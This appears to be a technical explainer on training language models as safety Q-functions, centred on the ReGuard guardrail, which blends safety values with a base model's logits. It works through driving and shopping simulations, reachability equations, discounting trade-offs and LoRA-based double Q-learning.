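# Safety Q-functions for language models: training on a safety margin and blending with the base model's logits

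## What a safety Q-function adds to a language model

A safety Q-function estimates how close a system will come to a defined failure if it takes a given action now. In a language model, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the function gives a safety estimate for every possible next token. Researchers create the function by fine-tuning a language model, or training it further, to output these estimates instead of predictions of text. During generation, they add the estimates to an ordinary model's token scores, which shifts its word choice towards safer continuations. The notion of safety comes from control engineering, which is used to design autopilots and robot controllers, and the technique of adding a second set of scores comes from research on steering generated text.

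*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that advises a driver. The car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, so the driver can steer but not brake, and its turning radius is 12 metres. Every half second, in which the car covers 5 metres, the assistant gives a short piece of advice, and the driver, played by a second language model, picks left, right or straight on. If a wide barrier blocked the road, the car would have to start turning at least 12 metres before it. The usual safety mechanism for a language model withholds any output that looks dangerous, which here would leave the driver without advice while the car travelled another 5 metres. If the driver was heading straight on from 20 metres away, two refusals would leave the car 10 metres from the barrier, too close to turn in time.

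Wording matters as well. In one version of the task the researchers instructed the simulated driver to follow only advice that sounds urgent, and otherwise to pick a different manoeuvre from the one recommended. They put the correct manoeuvre into the assistant's prompt, so the assistant's whole job is to phrase it in a way that works. "Steer left" and "This is urgent, steer left" carry the same instruction, and a filter that looks for harmful content would find nothing wrong with either. Only the second gets the car to turn left. (Pandya and colleagues do not propose that language models should drive cars. They chose driving because control engineers have long used it as a test case, and a good approximation of the right answer is available for comparison.)

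### How a language model picks a token

A language model generates text one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, which for the Llama 3 models has 128,256 entries. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every entry. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With z for a logit and T for the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses, the formula is

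P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The system then draws a token at random according to these probabilities (called "sampling"), appends it to the text, and starts again.

Suppose the advice so far reads "Steer" and only three next tokens are possible, with logits of 22 for "left", 21 for "right" and 19 for "straight". At T = 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7, and safety steering works by adjusting individual logits in this way. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps, and raising it narrows them. At T = 0.5 the probability of "left" rises to about 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to about 55%, while "straight" climbs to 12%.

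Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. With a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand tokens, the probabilities of the many absurd continuations add up, and *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) links this long tail to sampled text that is incoherent or off-topic. A common remedy is the top-p set, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced under the name nucleus sampling. The system keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets all other probabilities to zero, and rescales those it kept to sum to one. With p = 0.9 in the steering example, "left" and "right" together reach 96.5%, so the system drops "straight" and rescales the other two to 73% and 27%.

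The top-p set is smaller when the model is more confident. In examples from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the set holds only "4" after "2 + 2 =" but may hold more than fifty tokens after "I enjoy eating". The same guide gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. Safety steering can also use the set to identify which tokens are plausible as language. Pandya and colleagues let their safety training choose only among the base model's top-p tokens, with p at 0.9. This excludes every token outside the set, however safe it might be, which protects readability but limits what the steering can do.

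### Values, Q-values and the ordinary Bellman equation

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A state is the situation at a given moment, an action is one of the choices available in that state, and a policy is a rule for choosing among them. Each step brings a numerical reward. The value of a state is the total reward expected from then on under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma).

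A state's value measures how good that state is but doesn't specify which action to take next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, raises this problem before introducing the Q-function, which gives the total reward expected from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards. To choose well, a system then only has to compare the Q-values of the available actions.

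The ordinary Bellman equation makes these totals computable one step at a time. For a system that acts as well as possible from the next step onwards, it reads

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the next state is random, the equation averages over the possible next states.

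In the barrier example, suppose the driver gets a reward of 1 for every 5 metres of progress and −10 for a crash, and γ is 0.9. We can calculate the values by working backwards from the crash. At 5 metres from the barrier, the crash comes next, so the value is −10. At 10 metres it is too late to turn, but the car collects one more reward before the crash, so the value is 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. At 15 metres the driver can still turn. Driving straight on has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2. Turning earns nothing on this step but leads to open road, and if the open road has a value of 5, turning has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Turning has the higher Q-value because the Q-value of driving straight on includes the penalty for a crash three steps ahead.

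For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability distribution the model samples from. The arithmetic is the same, but a paragraph has too many possible continuations to work backwards through by hand, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the Q-function.

This equation sums rewards, so earlier gains can outweigh a crash. Ignoring the discount, if the penalty for crashing is 10, a drive that earns 1 on each of twenty steps and then crashes totals 10, while a drive that earns 5 and ends safely totals 5. A large enough penalty would reverse the ranking, but the definition of safe behaviour would then depend on a guessed number. A safety Q-function uses the same backward calculation but keeps the smallest safety margin along the way instead of the total, so earlier gains cannot offset a crash.

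### Safety filters, and guardrails that only refuse

Control engineers used safety filters for this kind of problem well before chatbots. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed dozens of variants and found the same three parts in all of them. A monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe. A fallback policy chooses actions only to avoid failure, regardless of the task. A switching rule, called the intervention scheme, determines when the fallback replaces or modifies the ordinary task policy's proposed action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives essentially the same definition. Most filters either keep the proposed action or replace it entirely, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), though the definition also allows gentler corrections.

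The monitor checks whether the fallback could still prevent every later failure after the proposed action, rather than whether the action itself causes a failure. In the car example, the fallback is a hard turn. At 20 metres, the driver proposes to go straight on. That would bring the car to 15 metres, where a hard turn still works, so the filter allows the action. At 15 metres, the driver proposes the same thing, but this would bring the car to 10 metres, where a hard turn no longer works, so the filter turns the car.

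Hsu and colleagues prove that this check is enough. If the fallback can keep the system safe at the start, and the filter only admits actions after which the fallback still could, the system stays safe indefinitely, whatever the task policy proposes. The fallback may never have to act, since the filter only needs to keep it available. The proof assumes that the monitor is right whenever it approves an action. Hsu and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds when a neural network has learned the monitor from data, and Pandya and colleagues likewise claim no formal guarantee for their system.

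The car at 10 metres is in an unsafe state even though it has not crashed, because it can no longer avoid crashing. Safety work on language models tends to blur this distinction between an unsafe state and a failure that has already happened. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

The standard guardrail for a language model is a classifier that reads the prompt or the output and blocks whatever it flags. Pandya and colleagues use Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned for this classification, as their example for comparison. Such a guardrail has a monitor but no recovery policy beyond refusal, and Pandya and colleagues describe Llama Guard's implicit policy as "stop". Stopping works when a user asks for instructions to build a bomb, because silence is a safe state and the system can stay in it indefinitely,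 but a car moving at 10 metres per second has no such state to fall back on.

The other weakness is timing. For their driving tests, Pandya and colleagues trained a Llama Guard equivalent on labels that record only whether the next step ends in failure. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would raise no alarm at 15 or 10 metres from the barrier. It would raise one at 5 metres, well after the last chance to turn. A better fallback would not help, because it would take over too late to avoid the crash.

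These ideas also apply beyond vehicles. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot recommends putting a bowl in the microwave, and the child picks a metal one. The harm follows from a sentence that no content classifier would flag. Specifying a microwave-safe bowl would be a better response than refusing to help, but the system would need to estimate what each possible sentence leads to and have some way of generating the safer one. The example is hypothetical, and chatbots pose a difficulty that cars do not. A car's distance to a barrier is easy to measure, whereas somebody has to think of hazards such as metal bowls in advance or find a way of learning about them.

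### From a margin to a sampled sentence

Pandya and colleagues' system, ReGuard, starts with a safety margin ℓ, which is positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed. For the car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping assistant, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. They fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in a simulator where its outputs have consequences, until the number it produces for each token is a Q-value for that margin. This Q-value estimates how low the margin will fall if the system outputs the token and acts as safely as possible from then on. To generate advice, they take the base model's logit for each candidate token, add the safety Q-value multiplied by a blending weight β, divide the sum by the temperature, apply softmax and sample. They add the sampled token to the text and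 repeat the calculation until the sentence is complete. The same Q-values can serve as the monitor of a safety filter, which intervenes on the ordinary agent only when they fall too low. Blending is meant to keep sentences readable, so when the answer is a single letter from a multiple-choice list, ReGuard skips it and picks the allowed token with the highest safety value.

This design combines ideas from safety filters for robots and vehicles with controlled text generation. Those filters grew out of the work of Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s and showed that one can determine whether capture occurs by tracking the closest distance between the players. In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac extended the theory to conversations between people and AI systems, without building such a system, and both also co-wrote the 2025 paper on ReGuard. Controlled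 text generation is more recent. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers a frozen language model with a separate scorer for unfinished text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) formulated this approach as reinforcement learning and showed that adding a value function's scores to the frozen model's logits is the optimal way to trade expected reward against drift from that model, token by token. Its value function predicts the reward of the finished response, whereas ReGuard's predicts the lowest point of a safety margin measured in the outside world.

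## The safety margin and the equation that carries it back in time

Training a safety Q-function requires first deciding what counts as failure. Control engineers do this by defining a failure set, which contains every state in which failure has already happened, such as every position where a car overlaps an obstacle. A state is either in the set or not, so they add a margin function ℓ, which also measures how close each state is to failure. Usually ℓ is the signed distance to the edge of the set, positive for states outside it and negative for states inside.

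In Pandya and colleagues' driving simulator, the road is 3 units wide and has two round obstacles. (Their prompts describe the road as 60 metres wide, so one unit is 20 metres.) The margin is the smallest of the car's distances to the two obstacles, the two sides of the road and the boundary at the road's starting end. A car in the middle of the road, 2 units from the starting end and 0.8 units from the nearer obstacle, has a margin of 0.8. The shopping margin is in dollars. With a $50 budget, a cart that holds only a $68.50 case of ginger ale, an example from their prompts, has a margin of −18.50.

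Neither margin refers to text. "Go straight on" is harmless advice 20 metres from a barrier and disastrous at 10 metres, so a fixed label on the sentence would be wrong at one of those distances. Pandya and colleagues instead let the simulated driver respond to the advice, move the car and measure the margin where it ends up. The measurement therefore reflects everything that happens between the advice and the car's final position, including a driver ignoring advice that doesn't sound urgent. It also requires a simulator that reproduces those consequences reliably, which many tasks for language models lack. Where there is no outcome to measure, a developer can use the score of an offensiveness classifier as the margin, but the margin then depends on the wording rather than its consequences.

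Pandya and colleagues leave the choice of failure set to "stakeholders" and describe safety specification as an open research area. They list possible sources: explicit rules, written or learned constitutions (lists of principles), vision-language models that inspect a scene, simulations that show an action's consequences before anyone judges it, and temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements such as "always" and "until". In their experiments, they wrote the margins by hand and fixed them before training. Even a simple margin can leave out something the user cares about. For example, an empty cart has the highest possible budget margin, so that margin alone gives the assistant no reason to keep anything the user wanted to buy.

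### The lowest margin still ahead

The margin describes only the present. A car 10 metres from the barrier has a margin of 10 metres, although it can no longer avoid the crash. The safety value V covers the future as well:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

For each policy, we find the lowest margin that occurs when the system starts in state s and follows that policy. V(s) is the highest of these minimums, so it assumes that the system makes the safest available choice at every step. The states with V ≥ 0 form the safe set. From any state outside it, every policy eventually leads to failure.

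In the barrier example, a hard turn carries the car 12 metres forward before it runs parallel to the barrier. If we ignore the road edges, the value of a car heading straight at the barrier is its distance minus 12, so it is 8 at 20 metres, 3 at 15 metres and −2 at 10 metres. At 10 metres, even the tightest turn would take the car 2 metres into the barrier.

Computing V doesn't require a search through every policy, because it satisfies a recursion:

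V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

As before, s′ is the next state. At 15 metres, going straight leads to a state with value −2, and turning leads to one with value 3. Turning is better, and its value of 3 is lower than the current margin of 15, so V is 3. The equation takes a minimum where the ordinary Bellman equation has a sum.

Pandya and colleagues instead use the margin just after the action and average the next value over the states that might follow. Averaging can hide a risk. If an action leads to a value of 1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8, well above zero despite a one-in-ten chance of failure. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the older, stricter formulation, in which an imaginary opponent controls the disturbances and tries to make the lowest margin as low as possible. *Generalizing Safety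 Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) also uses the average, but suggests replacing it with a risk measure or the worst of several sampled outcomes for more caution.

The shopping task fits this definition awkwardly. A cart that starts at $68.50 is already in the failure set, so the lowest margin over the run can't be higher than −18.50, whatever the assistant removes. The value can separate good removals from bad ones only if failure is judged at checkout. Pandya and colleagues score the task this way, counting a run as a success if the final total is under $50.

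### From Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to reinforcement learning

Control engineers call this analysis Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. "Hamilton-Jacobi" refers to the partial differential equation that replaces the recursion when time is continuous. "Reachability" refers to whether the system can reach, or avoid reaching, a given set of states. The standard numerical methods lay a grid over all possible states and solve the equation at every point. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has a million points for a car described by two coordinates and a heading, and a trillion for a system with six variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five continuous variables. In Pandya and colleagues' driving task, the guardrail receives the state as a text of about 370 tokens,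 each represented by 1,024 numbers, which is far too many variables for a grid.

Reinforcement learning works from samples instead. In temporal-difference learning, the system takes a step, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from its current estimates, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards the result. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that the update must be a contraction to guarantee convergence to the unique solution. An update is a contraction if applying it to any two sets of estimates shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a fixed factor. The ordinary Bellman equation has this property because it multiplies the next value by γ, the discount factor.

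The plain safety recursion can have more than one solution. Suppose a system can stay forever in a state with a margin of 2. The state's true value is 2, and the recursion reduces to V = min{2, V}. An estimate of 10 drops to 2 after one update, but an estimate of −5 stays at −5 because min{2, −5} = −5. Any number up to 2 satisfies the equation, so a learner that starts with too low an estimate for this state may never correct it.

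Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, found a discounted version of the problem with a unique solution that a contraction converges to. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried the idea over to reinforcement learning. They checked the results of Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. ReGuard's basic training equation has the same form:

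Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s₊) + γ · min{ ℓ(s₊), max Q(s₊, a₊) }

Here s₊ is the state after action a, and ℓ(s₊) is the margin there. The term max Q(s₊, a₊) is the safety value of the best action available in that state, so the equation assumes the best available action at every later step. The minimum is the lower of the margin at s₊ and the lowest margin still to come.

Hsu and colleagues (2021) and *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, both interpret the weights as probabilities. The run continues with probability γ and stops at s₊ with probability 1 − γ. If it stops, only the margin at s₊ counts. If it continues, the lower of the present margin and the future value counts. As γ approaches 1, the chance of stopping approaches zero and the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value.

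In the state with a constant margin of 2, the discounted equation corrects the bad estimate. At γ = 0.9, an estimate of −5 becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.3, then −3.67, and continues towards 2. Each update removes 10% of the remaining error. At γ = 0.99, an update removes only 1%, so halving the error takes 69 updates instead of 7. A contraction doesn't guarantee convergence for a neural network, and Hsu and colleagues' proof covers only a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair.

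### How discounting can change the sign

Lower values of γ speed up learning but give more weight to the present margin, which can hide a failure further ahead. The example below compares two paths of three steps each. Path A has wide margins and then fails, while path B stays close to the failure set but never enters it. The discounted values are computed backwards from the last step, where the value equals the margin.

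| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 1.5, 1.2, −0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Sum of margins | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Lowest margin | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | +0.18 | +0.31 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | −0.07 | +0.30 |

A system that added up the margins as rewards would choose path A. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value at path A's last step is −0.1. The value at the step before is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.03, and the value at the first step is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.177, which is positive although the path ends in failure. With γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives −0.087 and then −0.071, so the value at the first step is correctly negative.

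Path B still ranks above path A at γ = 0.9, so a system that only compared the two would choose correctly, but a monitor that treats every positive value as safe would approve both. The ranking can also be wrong. If path A's first margin were 3 instead of 1.5, its value at γ = 0.9 would be 0.327, higher than path B's.

How early the value turns negative to warn of a failure depends on γ and on the size of the failure. Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until a failure with a margin of −0.1. The value n steps before the failure is then 1 − 1.1 × γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, it is already positive one step before the failure, so there is no advance warning. At γ = 0.99, which Pandya and colleagues use between physical steps, it is negative up to nine steps before the failure. If the failure had a margin of −1, the value at γ = 0.99 would be negative up to 68 steps before it. Discounting therefore makes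 the sign of the value depend on the size of the failure, which it did not under the original minimum, much as the size of the crash penalty matters in a sum of rewards.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, argue that earlier discounted equations achieved a contraction by changing what the value means. Their equation instead discounts the margins themselves, multiplying each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time, which leaves the margin's sign unchanged. In discrete steps and the notation used here, the rule is V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ · max V(s′) }. At γ = 0.9, it gives path A a value of −0.08 and path B a value of +0.24. They prove that this update is also a contraction.

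The fix causes a problem on long runs. With a constant margin of 2, the rule becomes V = min{2, γV}, whose only solution is zero. More generally, any state that the system can keep safe forever has a value of zero, because repeated discounting shrinks even a large margin towards zero. The sign still separates safe states from unsafe ones if zero counts as safe, but the values no longer show which of two safe actions leaves more room. This would matter for a guardrail like ReGuard, which uses differences between safety values to choose words.

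### Adding a destination

A guardrail that only avoids failure has no reason to get anywhere. The simulated car can't stop, but it can drive in circles. Its turning circle is 24 metres across on a 60-metre road, so where the obstacles leave enough room it could circle forever with a positive margin. The driving tasks also require the car to reach the far end of the track. For this, Pandya and colleagues use the reach-avoid form of the equation, which Hsu and colleagues developed in 2021. It adds a target margin, ℓ_T, which is positive once the car has reached the target. In the simulator, ℓ_T is the car's position along the road minus 4.5. With ℓ_F for the failure margin, the equation becomes

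Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ ℓ_T(s₊), ℓ_F(s₊) } + γ · min{ ℓ_F(s₊), max{ ℓ_T(s₊), max Q(s₊, a₊) } }

The inner maximum lets the car succeed by being at the target now or by reaching it later. The minimum with ℓ_F means it must not fail on the way. Once the car has reached the target, later failures don't count. Without the discount, the value is positive only if the car can reach the target without failing first. Treating reaching the target and staying safe as separate problems and combining the answers wouldn't work, because from some states a system can reach the target or stay safe indefinitely, but not both.

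Hsu and colleagues compared this reach-avoid objective with an ordinary sum of costs. In their simulation, a point moved steadily upwards and could steer sideways to reach a box while avoiding obstacles. The sum-based version learned a decent solution only with a suitable penalty for failure, and even then its paths often ran close to the obstacles. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, it failed to steer around them from the central region, while the reach-avoid version got nearly every starting position right. The comparison on the first layout wasn't quite even, because the researchers set γ to 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the reach-avoid objective.

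Discounting also has the opposite effect in the reach-avoid equation. Before the car reaches the target, ℓ_T is negative, so the first term pulls the value down. Suppose a car is 0.45 units short of the target, then 0.2 short, then 0.05 past it, and stays at least 0.4 units clear of everything else. At γ = 0.9, the values are −0.02, +0.03 and +0.05, so the equation classes the first position as a failure although the car succeeds two steps later. At γ = 0.99, all three are positive. Hsu and colleagues prove that the exact discounted solution is positive only at states from which the car can succeed, though it can be negative at some of those states too.

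That proof doesn't extend to a neural network's approximation. In the same paper, the networks sometimes predicted success when the learned policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% to 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game. For the cars, simulating the learned policy forward from each state and trusting the outcome instead of the predicted value removed these errors. This brings the false-success rate to zero if the simulator is accurate, but it requires a simulation at every decision.

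### Margins learned from images and language

Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. We can write a margin by hand for distances or dollars, but no simple formula measures how close the bag is to spilling, even though a spill is easy to recognise in a picture. As with the car, the failure can be inevitable before it is visible. If the robot yanks up the bottom of the bag too fast, slowing down afterwards won't keep the sweets in.

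They first trained a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. They then trained a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe, and used its output as the margin. The classifier's loss function pushes the output above a small positive threshold for safe images and below the matching negative threshold for failures. They solved the same discounted safety equation inside the world model, so the learner could encounter simulated failures without causing real ones. Across the experiments, the best monitor reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms) of 0.984, and the filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with a policy that imitates demonstrations.

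The sign of a classifier's margin separates safe images from unsafe ones, but the margin isn't a distance, because training doesn't require an output of 0.8 to mean twice as much room as 0.4. The minimum in the equation still works, although the size of the resulting value is harder to interpret. Nakamura and colleagues also limit their claim to the robot's own representation of the world. A hazard that is missing from the training data may also be missing from the margin.

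The Skittles filter protects against one kind of failure and would need retraining for a new rule. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single safety Q-function that takes camera images and a rule written as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". In a task where a simulated robot had to place a block in a goal area, the robot hit a forbidden object in 76% of 50 episodes without the filter and in 46% with it. Task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the filter reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%.

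The filter responded to the sentence stating the rule. When the researchers steered the robot towards one of two objects in the block task, the robot touched that object in 74% of runs if the rule didn't mention it and in 26% if the rule named it. With objects absent from the filter's training, the collision rate for the named object rose to 52%, so the effect carried over only partly.

Even in these experiments, the margin came from exact distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could supply it instead. They asked eleven models whether each of 500 images, half of which showed failures, showed a stated rule being broken. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% but also wrongly flagged 64% of the safe images. Qwen3-VL-8B classed every image as safe. Missing a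 failure harms training beyond that one label, because the safety equation carries the incorrect positive margin back to the states that lead up to the failure.

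## Training a language model so that its logits are safety values

A language model outputs one logit for each possible next token, which is the form a safety Q-function needs. Pandya and colleagues therefore keep the output format of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and train the model until its 128,256 logits are safety Q-values. A logit of 0.4 for "left" then means the model predicts that the margin can be kept at about 0.4 or higher after that token.

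### One round of training

Training needs a simulator but no labelled examples. In the simplest of the three tasks, the model steers the car itself by answering a multiple-choice question. One round has five steps:

1. The simulator describes the situation in text: the distances to the goal and the road edges, the car's heading, and the distance and direction of each obstacle. The question offers three answers: steer right (A), straight (B) or left (C).
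2. The model computes a Q-value for every token and outputs the allowed token with the highest one. Sometimes it picks at random instead, so that training also covers the consequences of other choices.
3. The simulator turns the letter into a steering command, moves the car for half a second and measures the new margin.
4. The training program stores the old description, the token, the new margin and the new description in a replay buffer, a memory of recent steps.
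5. The program draws a small random batch from the buffer. For each stored step it computes the right-hand side of the discounted safety equation (the target), and adjusts the model so that its Q-value for the stored token moves towards the target.

The chance of a random choice starts at 95% and is multiplied by 0.7 every 20,000 iterations until it reaches 5%, after about 180,000 iterations.

The other two tasks use the same loop. When the model acts as a shopping assistant, it receives a 500- to 900-token outline of the web page and outputs the number of the element to click. When it advises a driver, it writes a message of up to 50 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simulates the driver and isn't trained.

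### Two networks from one model

The target in step 5 depends on the maximum of the model's own estimates. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) that this maximum tends to be too high. Suppose three tokens all have a true value of 0.3, and the model's estimates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimates average 0.3, but their maximum is 0.4. More generally, if m actions have the same true value and their estimates average to that value with a mean squared error of C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Each update passes the inflated value back to earlier states. In a safety Q-function, this can make a state look safe when the car can no longer avoid a crash.

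Double deep Q-learning reduces the bias with two copies of the network. The current network, which training adjusts, picks the best next token. The target network, which lags behind it, supplies that token's value. If the current network rates "left" at 0.5 and "right" at 0.3, and the target network rates them at 0.2 and 0.35, the current network picks "left" and the update uses 0.2. Taking the maximum from a single network would give 0.5 or 0.35. Hsu and colleagues had already combined this method with the reach-avoid equation, and Pandya and colleagues adopted their scheme. For the basic safety equation, the target is

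target = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s₊) + γ · min{ ℓ(s₊), Q_target(s₊, a*) }

where a* is the allowed token that the current network rates highest in the new state.

The target network also keeps training stable, because without it every adjustment to the model would immediately move the targets. In their Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues kept the target network fixed for a set number of steps and then replaced it with a copy of the current network. ReGuard's target network instead moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update, so it needs about 138 updates to close half of any gap between them.

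Using a second full copy of a language model as the target network would double the memory for weights. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) avoid a separate target network for this reason in *ShiQ*, a method for Q-learning with language models. Pandya and colleagues keep one but make it small with low-rank adaptation, a technique from *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains corrections to some of the weight matrices, each the product of two narrow matrices. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it consists of a 1,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 1,000 matrix, which together hold only 16,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and GPU memory by a factor of 3.

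ReGuard has two sets of these corrections, called adapters, on one frozen Llama model. Both have rank 8 and modify the query and value matrices, which help determine how the model combines information from earlier tokens. The model is the current network when the first set is active and the target network when the second is active. When neither is active, it is the original Llama model, whose token probabilities the training also needs. The GPU therefore holds only one copy of the frozen weights. This saves memory but not much computation, because each update still runs the stored texts through the whole model several times.

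*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (2024) also added adapters to a frozen model, in this case LLaMA-7B, and trained them to act in simulated kitchens and homes. It used the adapters to choose actions and a small added network to estimate values. It trained the adapters without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, because the randomness could make training less stable. ReGuard's adapters don't use dropout either.

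### Starting from ordinary logits

A new LoRA adapter has no effect until training changes it, so ReGuard's first Q-values are Llama's logits. Pandya and colleagues report that those logits have an average magnitude of 20 to 30, while their safety Q-values tend to have a magnitude of 0.5 to 1. One unit in the driving simulator is 20 metres, so a Q-value of 25 would mean 500 metres of clearance, but the road is only 60 metres wide.

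Clavier and colleagues identify this poor starting point as one reason ordinary Q-learning on a model's logits works badly. In their setting, the first updates would change the logits even if every reward were zero. They changed the Bellman equation so that the original logits already solve it in that case.

The minimum in ReGuard's equation corrects most of the error. If the new margin is 0.8 and the best next token has an estimate of 25, the target is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × min{0.8, 25} = 0.8. The first targets are therefore close to the margins one step ahead, and later updates lower them where a failure comes later. The ordinary Bellman equation doesn't cap the target this way. With a reward of zero, its target would be 0.99 × 25 = 24.75, and each further round of updates would remove only another 1% of the error.

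A second problem is that each update of this kind carries information back by only one token, as Clavier and colleagues point out. In a 50-token message, the outcome takes at least 50 updates to affect the first token's Q-value, and a crash three messages later would take about 150. The target network's lag slows this further. Clavier and colleagues changed their training loss so that a reward spreads across several tokens at once. ReGuard's equation extends only one token ahead, which matters little for one-letter answers but more for sentences.

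### Token time and physical time

In the advice task, the car stands still while the model writes, so Pandya and colleagues track two kinds of time. Token time advances with every token, while physical time advances only when the model outputs the end token, a special token that closes the message. The simulated driver then responds, the car moves 5 metres, and the simulator measures a new margin. The end token receives this new margin, and all earlier tokens in the message receive the old one because nothing in the world had changed when the model wrote them.

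The discount factor γ is 0.99 for the end token and 1 for the others. If 0.99 applied to every token, long messages would weaken the warning. In the earlier example of a slight failure, a discount of 0.99 gave at most nine steps of warning. That is 45 metres of road when each step is physical, but it might be less than one sentence of advice when each step is a token.

*Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024) analyses the same problem for ordinary rewards. It shows that choosing token by token leads to the same best message as choosing between whole messages, provided the discount factor within a message is 1. With a lower discount factor, the discrepancy between the two methods grows with the number of tokens. In its experiments, training with a discount factor of 1 performed better than training that discounted every token. The gap was larger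 in a programming task with actions of up to 128 tokens than in kitchen and household tasks with actions of 5 to 10 tokens.

In that paper, tokens inside a message get a reward of zero, which has no effect on a sum. A zero inside a minimum would cap every value at zero, so ReGuard uses the old margin instead. With γ = 1, the first term of the basic safety equation disappears, and the rule for a token a inside a message becomes

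Q(x, a) = min{ ℓ(s), max Q(x + a, a′) }

Here x is the text so far, x + a is that text with the token a added, and the maximum is over the tokens a′ that could follow. Since ℓ(s) stays the same throughout the message, no Q-value inside the message can exceed the present margin.

Suppose the car is 0.4 units (8 metres) from the nearest obstacle, and the model can give three pieces of advice:

| Advice | Q-value of ending the message there | Q-value of its last word |
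|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Steer right | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Steer straight | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The Q-values rule out "straight" but are the same for "left" and "right", although "left" is safer. Continuations tie like this whenever they all lead to a value above the present margin. In a trained network, small errors then determine which token has the highest value.

The ties have a limited effect in the advice task. The car covers 0.25 units per step, so its margin can rise by at most 0.25, and the end token's value can't exceed the new margin. The tied options therefore differ by less than 0.25. The ceiling also can't turn a positive value negative while the present margin is positive, so the monitor still works. The ties would hide larger differences in a task that starts in failure. If a cart were $18.50 over budget, every word of any message that improved it would have a value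 of −18.50, however large the improvement. The shopping task avoids this because its messages are one token long, so the token that selects an item also ends the step.

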